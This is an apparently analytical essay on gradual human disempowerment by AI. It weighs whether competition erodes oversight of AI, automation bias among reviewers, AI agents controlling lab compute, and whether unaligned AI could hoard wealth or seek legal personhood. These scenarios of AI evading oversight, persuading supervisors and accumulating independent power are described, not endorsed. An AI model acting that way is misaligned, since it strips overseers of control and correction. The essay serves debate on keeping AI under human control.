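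Faithful AI must also be about as cheap and effective as unfaithful AI. One of Davidson's critics expects extreme trade-offs between safety and performance, so competition would stop people from adopting aligned AI even after someone had worked out how to build it. The executive would then have to choose again, between an AI that serves her and one that keeps her in business.

Even a perfect AI delegate may not help a leader if everyone else has one too. Chin and colleagues note that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, so the many small handovers that Kulveit and colleagues describe can add up to a result nobody chose. If two manufacturers get equally good purchasing AIs, the AIs bid against each other for the same steel, and neither firm may end up better supplied. *Who's in Charge?* describes a related danger, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working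 alone even though the teams' work departs from what people value. A faithful delegate gets a leader the best result available, but her rivals' delegates help determine what is available, so it protects her much less from competition than from her own AI.

### People as supervisors of AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that things will get that far. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate the main idea that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, which happens a long series of steps after development. Governments, firms and individuals can intervene at many of these steps. If this is right, ordinary citizens as well as elites may keep their leverage, because the economy will still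 need them.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator. The machine does the heavy lifting, and the person's job is to operate, understand and control it. Software engineering is already beginning to change in this way. AI has sped up coding and debugging, but these were perhaps a third of the work. Engineers still have to decide what to build and understand the result well enough to be accountable for it. Narayanan says that when engines replaced oars, ships still needed sailors, who took on dozens of specialised roles for deciding where to go and how to get there.

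One premise is that organisations change slowly. When electricity arrived, factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. It took 40 years to work out the assembly line and reorganise work around it. Narayanan expects something similar for AI, which would give people time to adapt their institutions.

The argument also requires that AI continues to need supervision and that people can provide it. An agent that gets 70 percent of its tasks right might succeed at the same tasks every time, and a firm could then safely leave those to it. Or it might fail unpredictably on any of them, and someone would have to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan also thinks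 that evaluating AI is much harder to automate than building things with it, because the evaluator often has no clear test of success.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem to be particularly hard or to require scientific breakthroughs. On this view, people need only AI that stays within its limits and stops when told to, much as a crane operator needs a crane to do, whereas the leaders Davidson describes need AI that shares their aims.

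Finally, people have to want to remain in control. Narayanan rejects a future that Davidson is prepared to welcome, in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people. He calls it "already dystopian" even if the AI is aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government, and he expects preventing it to take hard political work. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so it can't by itself reassure someone who fears that competition will override the prescription.

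### What progress in 2026 did to these premises

The prediction that AI would be adopted slowly has held up fairly well. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Thompson does not share their optimism about safety. It is possible to accept the first view without the second, because an economy might change slowly while the few organisations with the best AI quickly hand over their most important decisions to it.

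It is less certain that AI will keep needing close supervision. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues criticised the experiment, noting that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code or explained what it counted as human intervention. But they accepted that it added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. The longer a system works without help, the less its supervisor resembles a crane operator, who watches the load throughout the lift.

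In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity need not be against anyone's interests, so the result doesn't strictly refute the prediction, but it weakens the assumption that a supervisor will resist a system that argues for its own plan.

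Narayanan makes an exception for a sudden break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. In September 2025 he and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan called it achievable in the laboratory, at least for goals that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) thought an AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, possibly sooner.

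Narayanan and Kapoor tested how close this was in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars to spend and six days to work. The original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed these reviewers, but abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data and answered criticism by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the findings tentative and plan to test newer models.

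People who expect elites to keep control would hold that view even if AI succeeded in improving itself, because many obstacles to rapid change lie outside the laboratory. A better model doesn't make a clinical trial finish sooner, and trials often take ten to fifteen years. That is a good reason to doubt that medicine will change overnight, but it is less reassuring about a chief executive's control of her company, since she can hand investment decisions to AI without waiting for a trial.

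Narayanan himself warns that people will gradually give up control if they treat agents as black boxes, giving an instruction and accepting whatever comes back, or if they use AI for tasks they have never mastered. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working with AI, and if he isn't exhausted at the end of the day, he concludes that he has left too much to it. A professor can choose to work this way, but a firm that asked the same of all its managers would be paying for hours that a less careful competitor saves.

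### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to five points:

1. Whether competition forces leaders to give up oversight. Kulveit and colleagues think it does, whereas Davidson doubts that the pressure is strong enough to make leaders act against their own interest in keeping power.
2. Whether owning AI and shares keeps owners in control, or only keeps them rich.
3. Whether AI that follows orders serves the person at the top or the organisation, and whether AI that is only partly aligned would stay that way.
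4. Whether a few dozen leaders, once warned, could agree to hold back.
5. Whether off-switches and required human approval still work once an organisation depends on its AI.

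## Whether competition forces leaders to give up oversight

Davidson asked for an estimate of how strongly competition would reward decisions that harm people. A rough estimate of how strongly competition would reward giving up oversight has to start with what a firm pays to check its AI's decisions and what it gains by checking them.

### When checking a decision pays

Suppose the chief executive employs buyers to review the orders that her purchasing AI proposes. Every review costs money, but only those that stop a mistake earn anything. A firm that cares only about profit will therefore review a decision only if

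(error rate without review − error rate with review) × loss per error > cost of review

The cost includes any delay as well as the buyer's time. In these invented cases a review costs $4.

| Case | Errors without review | Errors with review | Loss per error | Value of a review | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1% | 0.2% | $300 | $2.40 | No |
| Large orders | 1% | 0.2% | $600 | $4.80 | Yes |
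| Large orders, better AI | 0.5% | 0.1% | $600 | $2.40 | No |
| Large orders, less skilled reviewer | 1% | 0.5% | $600 | $3.00 | No |

At first the reviewer catches four in five of the AI's mistakes, and reviewing an order breaks even when a mistake would cost $500. The firm reviews only the orders where a mistake would cost more than that. Then it buys a better AI that makes half as many mistakes. The reviewer still catches four in five, but there are fewer to catch, so reviewing now breaks even at $1,000. The firm stops reviewing orders where a mistake would cost $600, and it would do so even if it had no competitors.

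In the last case, the reviewer has got worse even though the AI hasn't improved. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in an August 2026 position paper that long automation may erode the skills people need to supervise it, and that repeated requests for approval may make users pay less attention. If so, a firm that automates most of its buying can unintentionally make its remaining reviews worthless.

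AI's error rate is still far above 1 percent on many tasks. In April 2026, MIT researchers projected that by 2029 AI could succeed at most of the tasks they studied 80 to 95 percent of the time, counting minimally sufficient work as a success (ZDNET, *New MIT jobs report*, 2026). Even at 95 percent, one result in twenty would fail. If a reviewer caught four in five of those failures, paying $4 to check each result would save money whenever a failure cost more than $100. On these figures, many firms would still have a selfish reason to check AI's work at the end of the decade. They would lose that reason first for frequent, low-cost decisions that AI already makes well.

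### What the calculation leaves out

The firm counts only its own losses. Suppose a bad order costs it $600 and costs the town downstream another $900. With the better AI, a review costs $4 and prevents $6 of expected harm, but the firm would bear only $2.40 of that harm, so it drops the review even though the review is worth more than it costs. If a court made the firm pay for the town's losses, the firm would keep the review.

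The calculation also leaves out the value of staying in control. As long as buyers review orders, somebody in the firm knows how to buy steel and would notice if the AI began to favour an odd supplier. No single review produces this benefit, so a manager who decides order by order whether to skip the review will never count it. Ending review altogether can therefore be a mistake even if each decision to skip one was correct.

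An executive who does count it can work out what it costs her. With the better AI, each review of a large order loses the firm a net $1.60. At 100,000 such orders a year, she pays $160,000 to keep people who understand the firm's purchases. A firm that earns $50 on each order can easily afford that, but one that earns $1 can't, and a rival that has sacked its buyers will drive it out of business. Competition therefore forces her to give up oversight only when oversight is expensive compared with the firm's profits. The pessimists need to show that this will be common and will apply to the decisions that matter most.

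They have one good argument for expecting oversight to become more expensive. As rivals speed up, the delay may come to cost far more than the buyer's wages, and the $4 in the example might become $40. The executive could respond by having one order in twenty, chosen at random, checked after it had gone out. She would then pay an average of 20 cents per order, and the checks wouldn't delay any orders. Her buyers would miss most individual mistakes, but they would probably notice if the AI started making more of them.

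Mistakes may also come all at once. A hundred copies of one AI may all trust the same failing supplier, and the systems of different firms may react to one another, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 flash crash. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats that crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control. An average error rate from quiet years is a poor guide to simultaneous mistakes, so a firm that relies on it will tend to check too little.

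### Keeping the aim and the power to replace the AI

The robotaxi company Waymo has already gone from constant review to none. It first ran its cars with safety drivers in a fenced part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and reliable sunshine, and later removed the drivers. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. A safety driver costs the same per hour no matter how rarely the car errs, so a company in Waymo's position would eventually lose money by keeping one.

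Waymo's managers kept control of the company when they removed the drivers. Passengers still choose the destination, and managers choose the cities and can take the cars off the road. Waymo handed over the driving and decisions about how to do it, such as when to brake or change lanes, but people still set the aims. Similarly, the chief executive could stop reviewing orders and still rule out suppliers that pollute rivers.

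Competition may push an owner to cut reviews of her AI's work, but it also gives her a reason to keep the power to replace the AI. If a better system comes out, a firm that can switch to it will have an advantage over one that can't. She might pay for a second system to plan a small share of her firm's orders, so that she can compare the two and switch quickly. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that strict oversight puts firms at a disadvantage is plausible where reviews are expensive, but it doesn't follow that firms are at a disadvantage when their owners set the AI's aim or change suppliers.

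She could still lose control of the aim if she gives up reviews. If she relies on the AI's own reports, she may not notice that the aim has changed, and if every system on the market shares a fault, changing vendors won't help unless she still has human buyers. Independent audits and a small trained staff would be fairly cheap remedies. Price is a harder problem, because she may not be able to afford an AI that respects her wish about rivers if it costs 10 percent more. Owners of steelworks have always had to give up expensive principles or lose customers, but today their employees sometimes share those principles and work for less or refuse to carry out an order. A firm run by AI wouldn't have employees who could do this.

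Skorburg doubts that the present gap between AI's capability and its reliability will last. He compares the most capable models to Ferraris and says that most people would do better with the reliability of a Corolla. He thinks the gap protects against a sudden takeover for now, but he worries more about how it will close, because most routes to reliable AI involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do. Waymo, for example, started in a place that suited its self-driving cars. A firm that reorganises its suppliers and records to suit its purchasing AI will make the AI more reliable, but will also make it harder to return to its old way of working.

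### Where competition is weak

Weak competition lets leaders keep oversight, though they may still give it up to save money. A monopolist can afford to review decisions that a firm in a crowded market can't, but if it wants only profit, it will drop the same unprofitable reviews as other firms, because the calculation above doesn't depend on having rivals.

Regulation removes the disadvantage more directly, by making every firm bear the cost. An airline can't undercut its rivals by sacking its pilots, because the law requires all airlines to have pilots on passenger flights. Kulveit and colleagues discuss similar requirements for human oversight of AI, and limits on its autonomy in selected areas. They concede that such rules could sacrifice some of AI's benefits, tempt firms to evade them, and work less well unless many countries adopt them. A national rule protects manufacturers that sell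 only at home well, but exporters still face foreign rivals that don't have to follow it.

Firms with a large lead can also give up some of it to be more cautious, if they know how large it is. The size of a lead is hard to judge in AI because companies release models quickly and keep their best work secret. Google alone released four variants of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November 2026 (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). A developer that takes an extra month for checks may lose its lead unless its rivals agree to slow down too.

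Some parts of government face much more competition than others. A tax office has no rival that can take its taxpayers by answering them faster, so a minister who wants officials to review disputed assessments can usually arrange it by spending more. An air force does have rivals, so the argument that competition removes oversight applies much better to defence than to most of what a state does. It also applies better to firms with thin profits than to the few rich companies that dominate AI.

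### What companies hand over now

Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, looked at how more than twenty companies experimented with generative AI. The MIT team interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers at large employers, mainly in health care, retail, manufacturing and finance. In the applications they studied, people did less of the work themselves and supervised more of it. Some customer service staff stopped talking to customers and began overseeing a bot that did. Armstrong and Shah compare them to machinists who stopped operating mills by hand and began watching a computer program do it.

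These companies delegated tasks and some choices about how to do them, but kept control of the aims. Managers also had considerable freedom in how they used the technology. Some firms blocked ChatGPT at first because they feared it would leak their data or produce false information. Later, some used AI to let novices do skilled work, while others built tools that required at least as much expertise as before. Armstrong and Shah take this variety as evidence that management matters, and object to executives who talk about AI as if it were a hurricane. If competition determined how much to delegate, similar firms would probably have made more similar choices.

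However, the study covers only the first years of adoption, and its companies are large, so they could probably afford to experiment. Interviews also can't show which companies will survive the next ten years. While AI makes a moderate number of mistakes, the cost of review would lead firms to move people from doing work to supervising it, but the same calculation would later lead firms to remove the supervisors. Armstrong and Shah note that operators in nuclear power are well paid, while people who mind automated factory equipment often earn less and are hard to hire. Firms already seem unwilling to pay much for supervision where mistakes cost little.

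Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people give the company's coding agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. New users let it act without asking permission for each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. They left more of the how to the agent but still decided what the program should do. However, these were programmers choosing for themselves, not firms setting a policy.

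### What AI laboratories hand over

AI developers face fierce competition and have the best AI, so one would expect them to give up oversight first. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The same article cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 percent of their code in 2025. Google had delegated the task of writing most of its new code to AI, but its engineers still had to approve the result.

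In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

That number is reassuring about complete automation but is weaker evidence about control. An engineer who spends a day redesigning a change has steered it, and perhaps so has one who types a single sentence and accepts the result. To judge whether the engineers had effective control, we would want to know how often they rejected or altered the AI's work, and whether they were right to. The remaining 12 percent may also be trivial or important. On its face, the figure shows that Google has delegated many tasks and some of the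 decisions about how to do them.

One project at Google does report a rejection rate. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) had the model speed up a program of roughly 205,000 lines and left it to work out how. It ran unsupervised for eleven hours. In the morning the engineers reviewed its proposals, adopted two and rejected four. The two they adopted cut one kind of preparation time by about 40 percent in long sessions and made the software load 21 percent faster.

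Six proposals are too few to establish an error rate, and Google published the account to promote a new model. But the account does show that a company can gain most of the speed of an unattended system and still review what matters. Over the eleven hours, the engineers reviewed only the changes that would reach users. Such reviews take little effort compared with the work they cover, and skipping them would have been a mistake when four of the six proposals failed.

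Six weeks after the October report, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already controlled part of the computing resources Google uses to develop the next generations of Gemini.

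The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could speed up many steps while people still limit the overall pace. But giving AI agents control over computing resources is more serious than letting them write code. A laboratory has many more ideas than it has computers to test them on, so whoever allocates the computers influences which ideas succeed. The agents' control over computing could therefore let them shape the laboratory's goals as well. How much this matters depends on how much of the computing they control and whether a researcher can overrule them without losing weeks, and neither is public.

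Kavukcuoglu also told the *Financial Times* that Google would never fully drop human oversight, as Faisal reports. He may well mean it, but one person glancing at a dashboard would be enough to keep that promise, so a company could keep it and still lose most of its effective control.

### How often people overrule AI advice

Reviewers protect a firm only if they reject bad advice. If they rarely overrule an AI, they may be missing its mistakes, or the AI may rarely be wrong. Researchers therefore have to plant mistakes in the AI's advice and check whether reviewers catch them.

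In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to roughly 45 percent.

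If the firm's buyers caught only one mistake in five, as the least experienced radiologists did, a review of a $600 order would be worth $1.20 with the original AI instead of $4.80, and the firm would be right to stop paying for it. The experiment tested single medical judgements, so it shows people deferring to AI about a task, not about aims. It was also short, and a buyer might learn over the years where her AI goes wrong. Still, it undermines the idea that an organisation keeps control as long as a person has to approve the result. A better measure of control is whether that person catches planted errors, which a firm could easily test every month.

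### Armed forces

Military decision-support software combines reports from sensors and other sources and suggests targets or plans for an officer to approve. Competition is as strong here as anywhere, because the side that decides too slowly may lose people or territory. Even so, skipping human review can help or hurt, depending on the situation. A crew facing an incoming missile doesn't have ten minutes for a review, but a staff planning next month's offensive does, and a bad plan would do far more harm than the delay.

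Human approval may provide little oversight when time is short. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men in the aircraft. The crew had formal authority to hold fire but depended on the system to identify the aircraft. By delegating identification to the system, the military had also delegated much of the decision to shoot.

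Horowitz and Kahn studied this kind of reliance in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), using an aircraft-identification exercise with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training helps, but that a little could be worse than none. However, the participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, so the results may not apply to officers in combat.

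Nobody in either case handed over control of a war's aims. Even when a commander lets software pick the order of targets, the government still decides whom to fight and what peace terms it would accept. But if two rivals both let AI respond to attacks within seconds, a clash might escalate before either government had decided whether it wanted a war, and choosing aims afterward would be too late to matter.

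### Whether the public would stand by

So far the calculation has treated the loss from an error as fixed, but angry customers and voters can raise it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out such reactions. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse, such as profits that pay for lobbying, but in Jedlička's reading they include none that would slow the process, and people in their scenario watch passively as society moves towards catastrophe.

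Jedlička's critique rests on what he calls social mechanisms, recurrent processes by which people and institutions change how a technology spreads:

- People act on what they believe about AI, even if the belief is wrong. Customers who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it whatever the true cause.
- Losers mobilise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters bargained over AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.
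- Countries differ. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's grip on the economy could each lead AI down a different path from the American one.
- Early decisions about technology and law are hard to reverse, so a small event can send a whole industry in a new direction.
- Some people grow attached to AI companions, while others resist whatever seems to limit their freedom.

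He calls the possible result a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological one. This break could stop AI development before it reaches the feared threshold, in which case the prediction of disempowerment would have helped to prevent disempowerment.

If Jedlička is right, there may be less competitive pressure to drop oversight. A firm whose unsupervised AI harms someone might face a boycott or a strike as well as the direct loss, and a frightened legislature might require human reviewers everywhere. In the example, if public anger raised the loss from $600 to more than $1,000, reviews would be profitable again even with the better AI.

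Kulveit and colleagues consider why people wouldn't notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that the companies that gain from replacing people will also influence the state and public opinion, which people would need to resist. AI may also give governments unprecedented influence over what people think and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

This reply works best against the hope that protest will be enough. The machine-breakers fought hard, but textile production mechanised anyway, and Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Differences between countries can also support the pessimists' case, since a country that restrains its firms may lose business to one that doesn't. But the reply doesn't show that resistance will fail. Companies have lobbied against labour laws for two centuries and have often lost, and they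 may lose more often while they still need their employees. Jedlička's critique is therefore strongest for the near future, before AI has replaced the people who might strike.

He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest or revolution suddenly interrupts them. That is little comfort to a chief executive, because by then her firm may have lost the employees who could take over buying from the AI, and the crowd may want her removed too.

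## Whether owning AI and shares keeps owners in control

A chief executive who loses control of her firm to its AI may still own much of it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that ownership would keep some people powerful. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of machines, land and companies, and those owners are human. They needn't be good investors, because AI can invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. Davidson expects great inequality because few people own much, but he sees no reason for the human share of income to fall.

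Even if AI does earn wages, he argues, competition between AI systems may push their pay down to what it costs to run them, leaving them nothing to save. If they could still save, he adds, governments could tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

On this view, the danger is that a few owners end up with nearly everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell argues that under full automation, a steeply progressive global tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The best returns increasingly come from companies that don't sell shares to the public. In Trammell's example, the sultan of Oman can invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an American can't do so from an ordinary retirement account.

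### Why owners might miss the new wealth

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that even if people owned all the world's capital at the start, their share could still shrink without anyone stealing it. Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, and the new factories and railways needed huge investments. Yet within 100 to 200 years, they had become minor players at best.

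Millidge thinks families with great estates lost their place partly because capital shifted from farmland to factories, which earned higher returns and could expand much faster. This let people who had started with one small mill overtake them. In an AI economy, the new form of capital might be computing power or the AI systems themselves. Diversifying through index funds might not fully protect owners, because these funds mostly hold companies that are already large, while much of the growth in such a period comes from new firms. Some of these firms grow on their own profits and don't need outside investors.

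Landlords also lacked information about industry. Everyone knew roughly what a field would yield, so a landlord could set a rent that took nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus. But only the industrialist knew what a mill on the same field would earn, so he could pay the going rent and keep the rest. Millidge expects AI systems to have the same advantage over the people who supply their capital, and to build up fortunes by keeping what they earn beyond the cost of that capital.

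But the mill owner was a free man who kept his profits. An AI could keep its profits only if it worked for itself, and Millidge concedes that companies have little direct economic incentive to build such an AI, since one that strictly follows people's wishes is more useful. He expects independent AI to arise anyway, through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. One commenter replied that the comparison would change completely if AI faithfully served its owners. It would be as if aristocrats who held a given share of the capital also had the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

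### What happened to the English landowners

Duvenaud uses the same example. He told 80,000 Hours that English aristocrats had land and connections, and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but largely missed out on the new wealth and ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms".

Historians describe a slower decline and more adaptable landowners. Eric Evans writes that the landed interest was "far from eclipsed" in the first phase of the Industrial Revolution. Owners of more than about 10,000 acres strengthened their position, largely at the expense of smaller landowners. Rothery, a historian of the gentry, writes that scholars have found that landed families willingly invested in mining, railways and urban ventures.

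*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) examined the estates that hereditary peers left when they died. It found that the decline began only after the First World War, well over a century after the first factories, and had no link to the price of farmland. Peers declined along with rich people in general, whose share of wealth shrank over the twentieth century. Some of the apparent fall may also be money that peers sheltered from inheritance tax. Duvenaud is right that they became poorer for a time, but missing out on industry doesn't seem to have been the main reason.

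Britain may be a lucky case, though. Commenters on Millidge's post cited the French royal family and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples, and one said we mostly notice the royals who survived. Revolutions and land reform ruined many old families elsewhere. Those families lost their property because the state took it or stopped protecting it, which is a different risk from investing badly.

Many of the new industrialists came from the middle class, even though the rich had the most money to invest. In *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Doepke and Zilibotti (2008) propose that this happened because parents taught their children attitudes that suited the family's source of income. Craftsmen and merchants earned little while they learned their trade, so they raised patient, hard-working children, while landowners, who could count on their rents, raised children to enjoy leisure.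 The middle class was therefore more patient and hard-working when factories made those traits profitable.

If Doepke and Zilibotti are right, AI could supply much of what the aristocrats lacked. A good AI investor would manage an idle heir's money patiently and diligently, though she might still spend too much of it.

Britain's landowners are a better example of losing power than of losing wealth. They once dominated the country's government, and many of their descendants are rich but no longer have that power.

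### How quickly a small share could grow

Suppose AI systems that serve no human direct 1 percent of the world's wealth. People direct the other 99 percent, either themselves or through AI that serves them. If the AI systems' wealth grows faster by g per year, the ratio between the two fortunes starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by e^(gt) after t years. The fortunes are equal when e^(gt) = 99, which gives

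t = ln(99) / g

The table also shows what happens if the AI systems start with only 0.1 percent.

| Growth gap per year | Years to parity from 1% | Years to parity from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 1 point | 460 | 691 |
| 5 points | 92 | 138 |
| 20 points | 23 | 35 |

If the AI systems' initial share were ten times smaller, they would take only 50% longer to reach parity. They would eventually become richer than humanity with any lasting gap, but would never catch up without one. The dispute is therefore about what could cause a gap and how long it would last.

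People could become much richer in the meantime. If their wealth grew by 3 percent a year and the AI systems' wealth by 8 percent, people would be about sixteen times richer by the time their share of the total fell to half. Roger asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. In this example they wouldn't lose it, though their share of total wealth would shrink.

Millidge does a similar calculation without a growth gap. If owners lost 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each "economic generation", it would take 69 generations to halve, or nearly seven centuries if each generation lasted ten years. But Millidge thinks established owners keep less than half of the value each generation. Even if they kept half, they would have 3 percent left after five generations. Rapid growth would also shorten the generations.

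The calculation assumes that no wealth flows back to people. Suppose AI systems gain 1 percent of people's wealth in each generation, but taxes return 4 percent of the AI systems' wealth to people. The human share then settles at 4/(1 + 4), or 80 percent. A fairly modest tax could thus stop a small leak from doing much damage, provided people can still collect it.

### Copying whatever works

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the best reason to expect no gap. The assumption is that a group of people could copy anything an unaligned AI with similar resources does to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain about as much. In Christiano's example, too, unaligned AI has 1 percent of the world's resources and people have 99 percent. If the people split into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and every group copies the AI's strategy, then by symmetry each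 group should do as well as the AI. People should therefore end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

Copying requires AI that is as capable as the unaligned kind and works for its owner. The researcher Wei Dai doubted that an AI could meet both requirements. An AI that follows its owner's wishes will also act on her mistakes, and some strategies may be too complex for her to understand, let alone copy. Christiano answered that the owner wouldn't have to pick the strategy. She could tell her AI to make money and keep her in control of it, or to acquire influence she could use later. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier proposals had involved much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment.

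Christiano's answer seems adequate for investing, where an owner can state her aim in a sentence and compare returns. It is weaker when her aim is to stay in control, because she may not be able to tell whether the AI is achieving that.

Even with perfectly faithful AI, several things could still produce a gap:

- People spend money on themselves. If both sides earn 10 percent a year but people spend 3 percent of their wealth and the AI systems spend nothing, parity comes after 153 years. A billionaire who spends a thousandth of her fortune each year would have some 4,600 years.
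- Faithful AI may cost more or perform worse. If using it reduced returns by two points a year, parity would come after 230 years.
- AI may be good at getting people to accept bad deals. A commenter on Millidge's post thought this a reason to expect people to lose their capital faster than today's economy would suggest.
- People may give resources away. Christiano worried that some would hand theirs to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

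Spending would hurt ordinary savers much more than the very rich. Bad deals and misguided gifts are more dangerous for elites, because one persuaded billionaire can hand over more wealth than a million persuaded pensioners could.

Limited access to private AI companies is a less convincing cause, though Duvenaud and a critic of Davidson's both pointed to it. As another commenter replied, the rules that keep most people out would also keep most AI systems out. The critic thought AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and build on their advantage, but the commenter asked why people with the same access and equally good AI couldn't keep up. Davidson concluded that such rules would favour the few people allowed to invest, at the expense of both AI and everyone else.

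### Whether AI could save its wages

Davidson argues that AI systems would have no income left to save, which resembles Malthus's argument about human populations. If an AI worker earned more than it cost to run, someone would build more computers and run more copies until the extra pay disappeared. People would then have all the disposable income.

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic asked why this should protect anyone. The critic argued that, by the same logic, monkeys would have nothing to fear from a human economy, because humans would multiply until they had nothing to spare. Davidson thought the cases differed because nobody in the human economy produces goods for monkeys, whereas businesses in an AI economy would produce goods for people with money.

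The critic also compared AI systems to companies. Competition pushes a company's revenue towards its costs, yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the surplus and gain lasting advantages, for example because their product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but thought they might come close.

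The critic's argument is stronger than Davidson's. Low average wages would prevent most AI systems from saving, but a few could still get rich, and a few are enough for the critic's argument to hold. If one AI in a thousand had a skill or a network that others couldn't copy, it could keep saving and reinvesting while the rest barely covered their costs. Davidson's argument does make AI systems less likely to start with a large share of wealth, which would give owners more time.

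Taxation might also be harder than it sounds. The critic pointed out that AI systems could form organisations and blur the line between spending on themselves and investing in their business. A person who buys a yacht is plainly consuming, but when an AI buys more computers, it may be hard to tell whether it is spending on itself or expanding its firm. Davidson called this a distinctive way for AI preferences to tilt the economy, and noted that it could happen even if AI earned no wages.

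### Owning money and directing it

Under current law, an AI has no legal right to keep money it earns. Rob Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that this couldn't last, because some AI systems would campaign for legal personhood and would be hard to refuse if they had become the most productive, persuasive and charismatic beings around. Duvenaud agreed that the situation would be very unstable, but called the subject fuzzy and far in the future.

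Davidson doesn't see why competition would force people to give AIs property rights, since a firm gains nothing by giving its AI ownership of the company. He thinks people might do so out of sympathy. Sympathy could be powerful, but voters and legislators can resist it in a way that a firm can't resist a cheaper rival.

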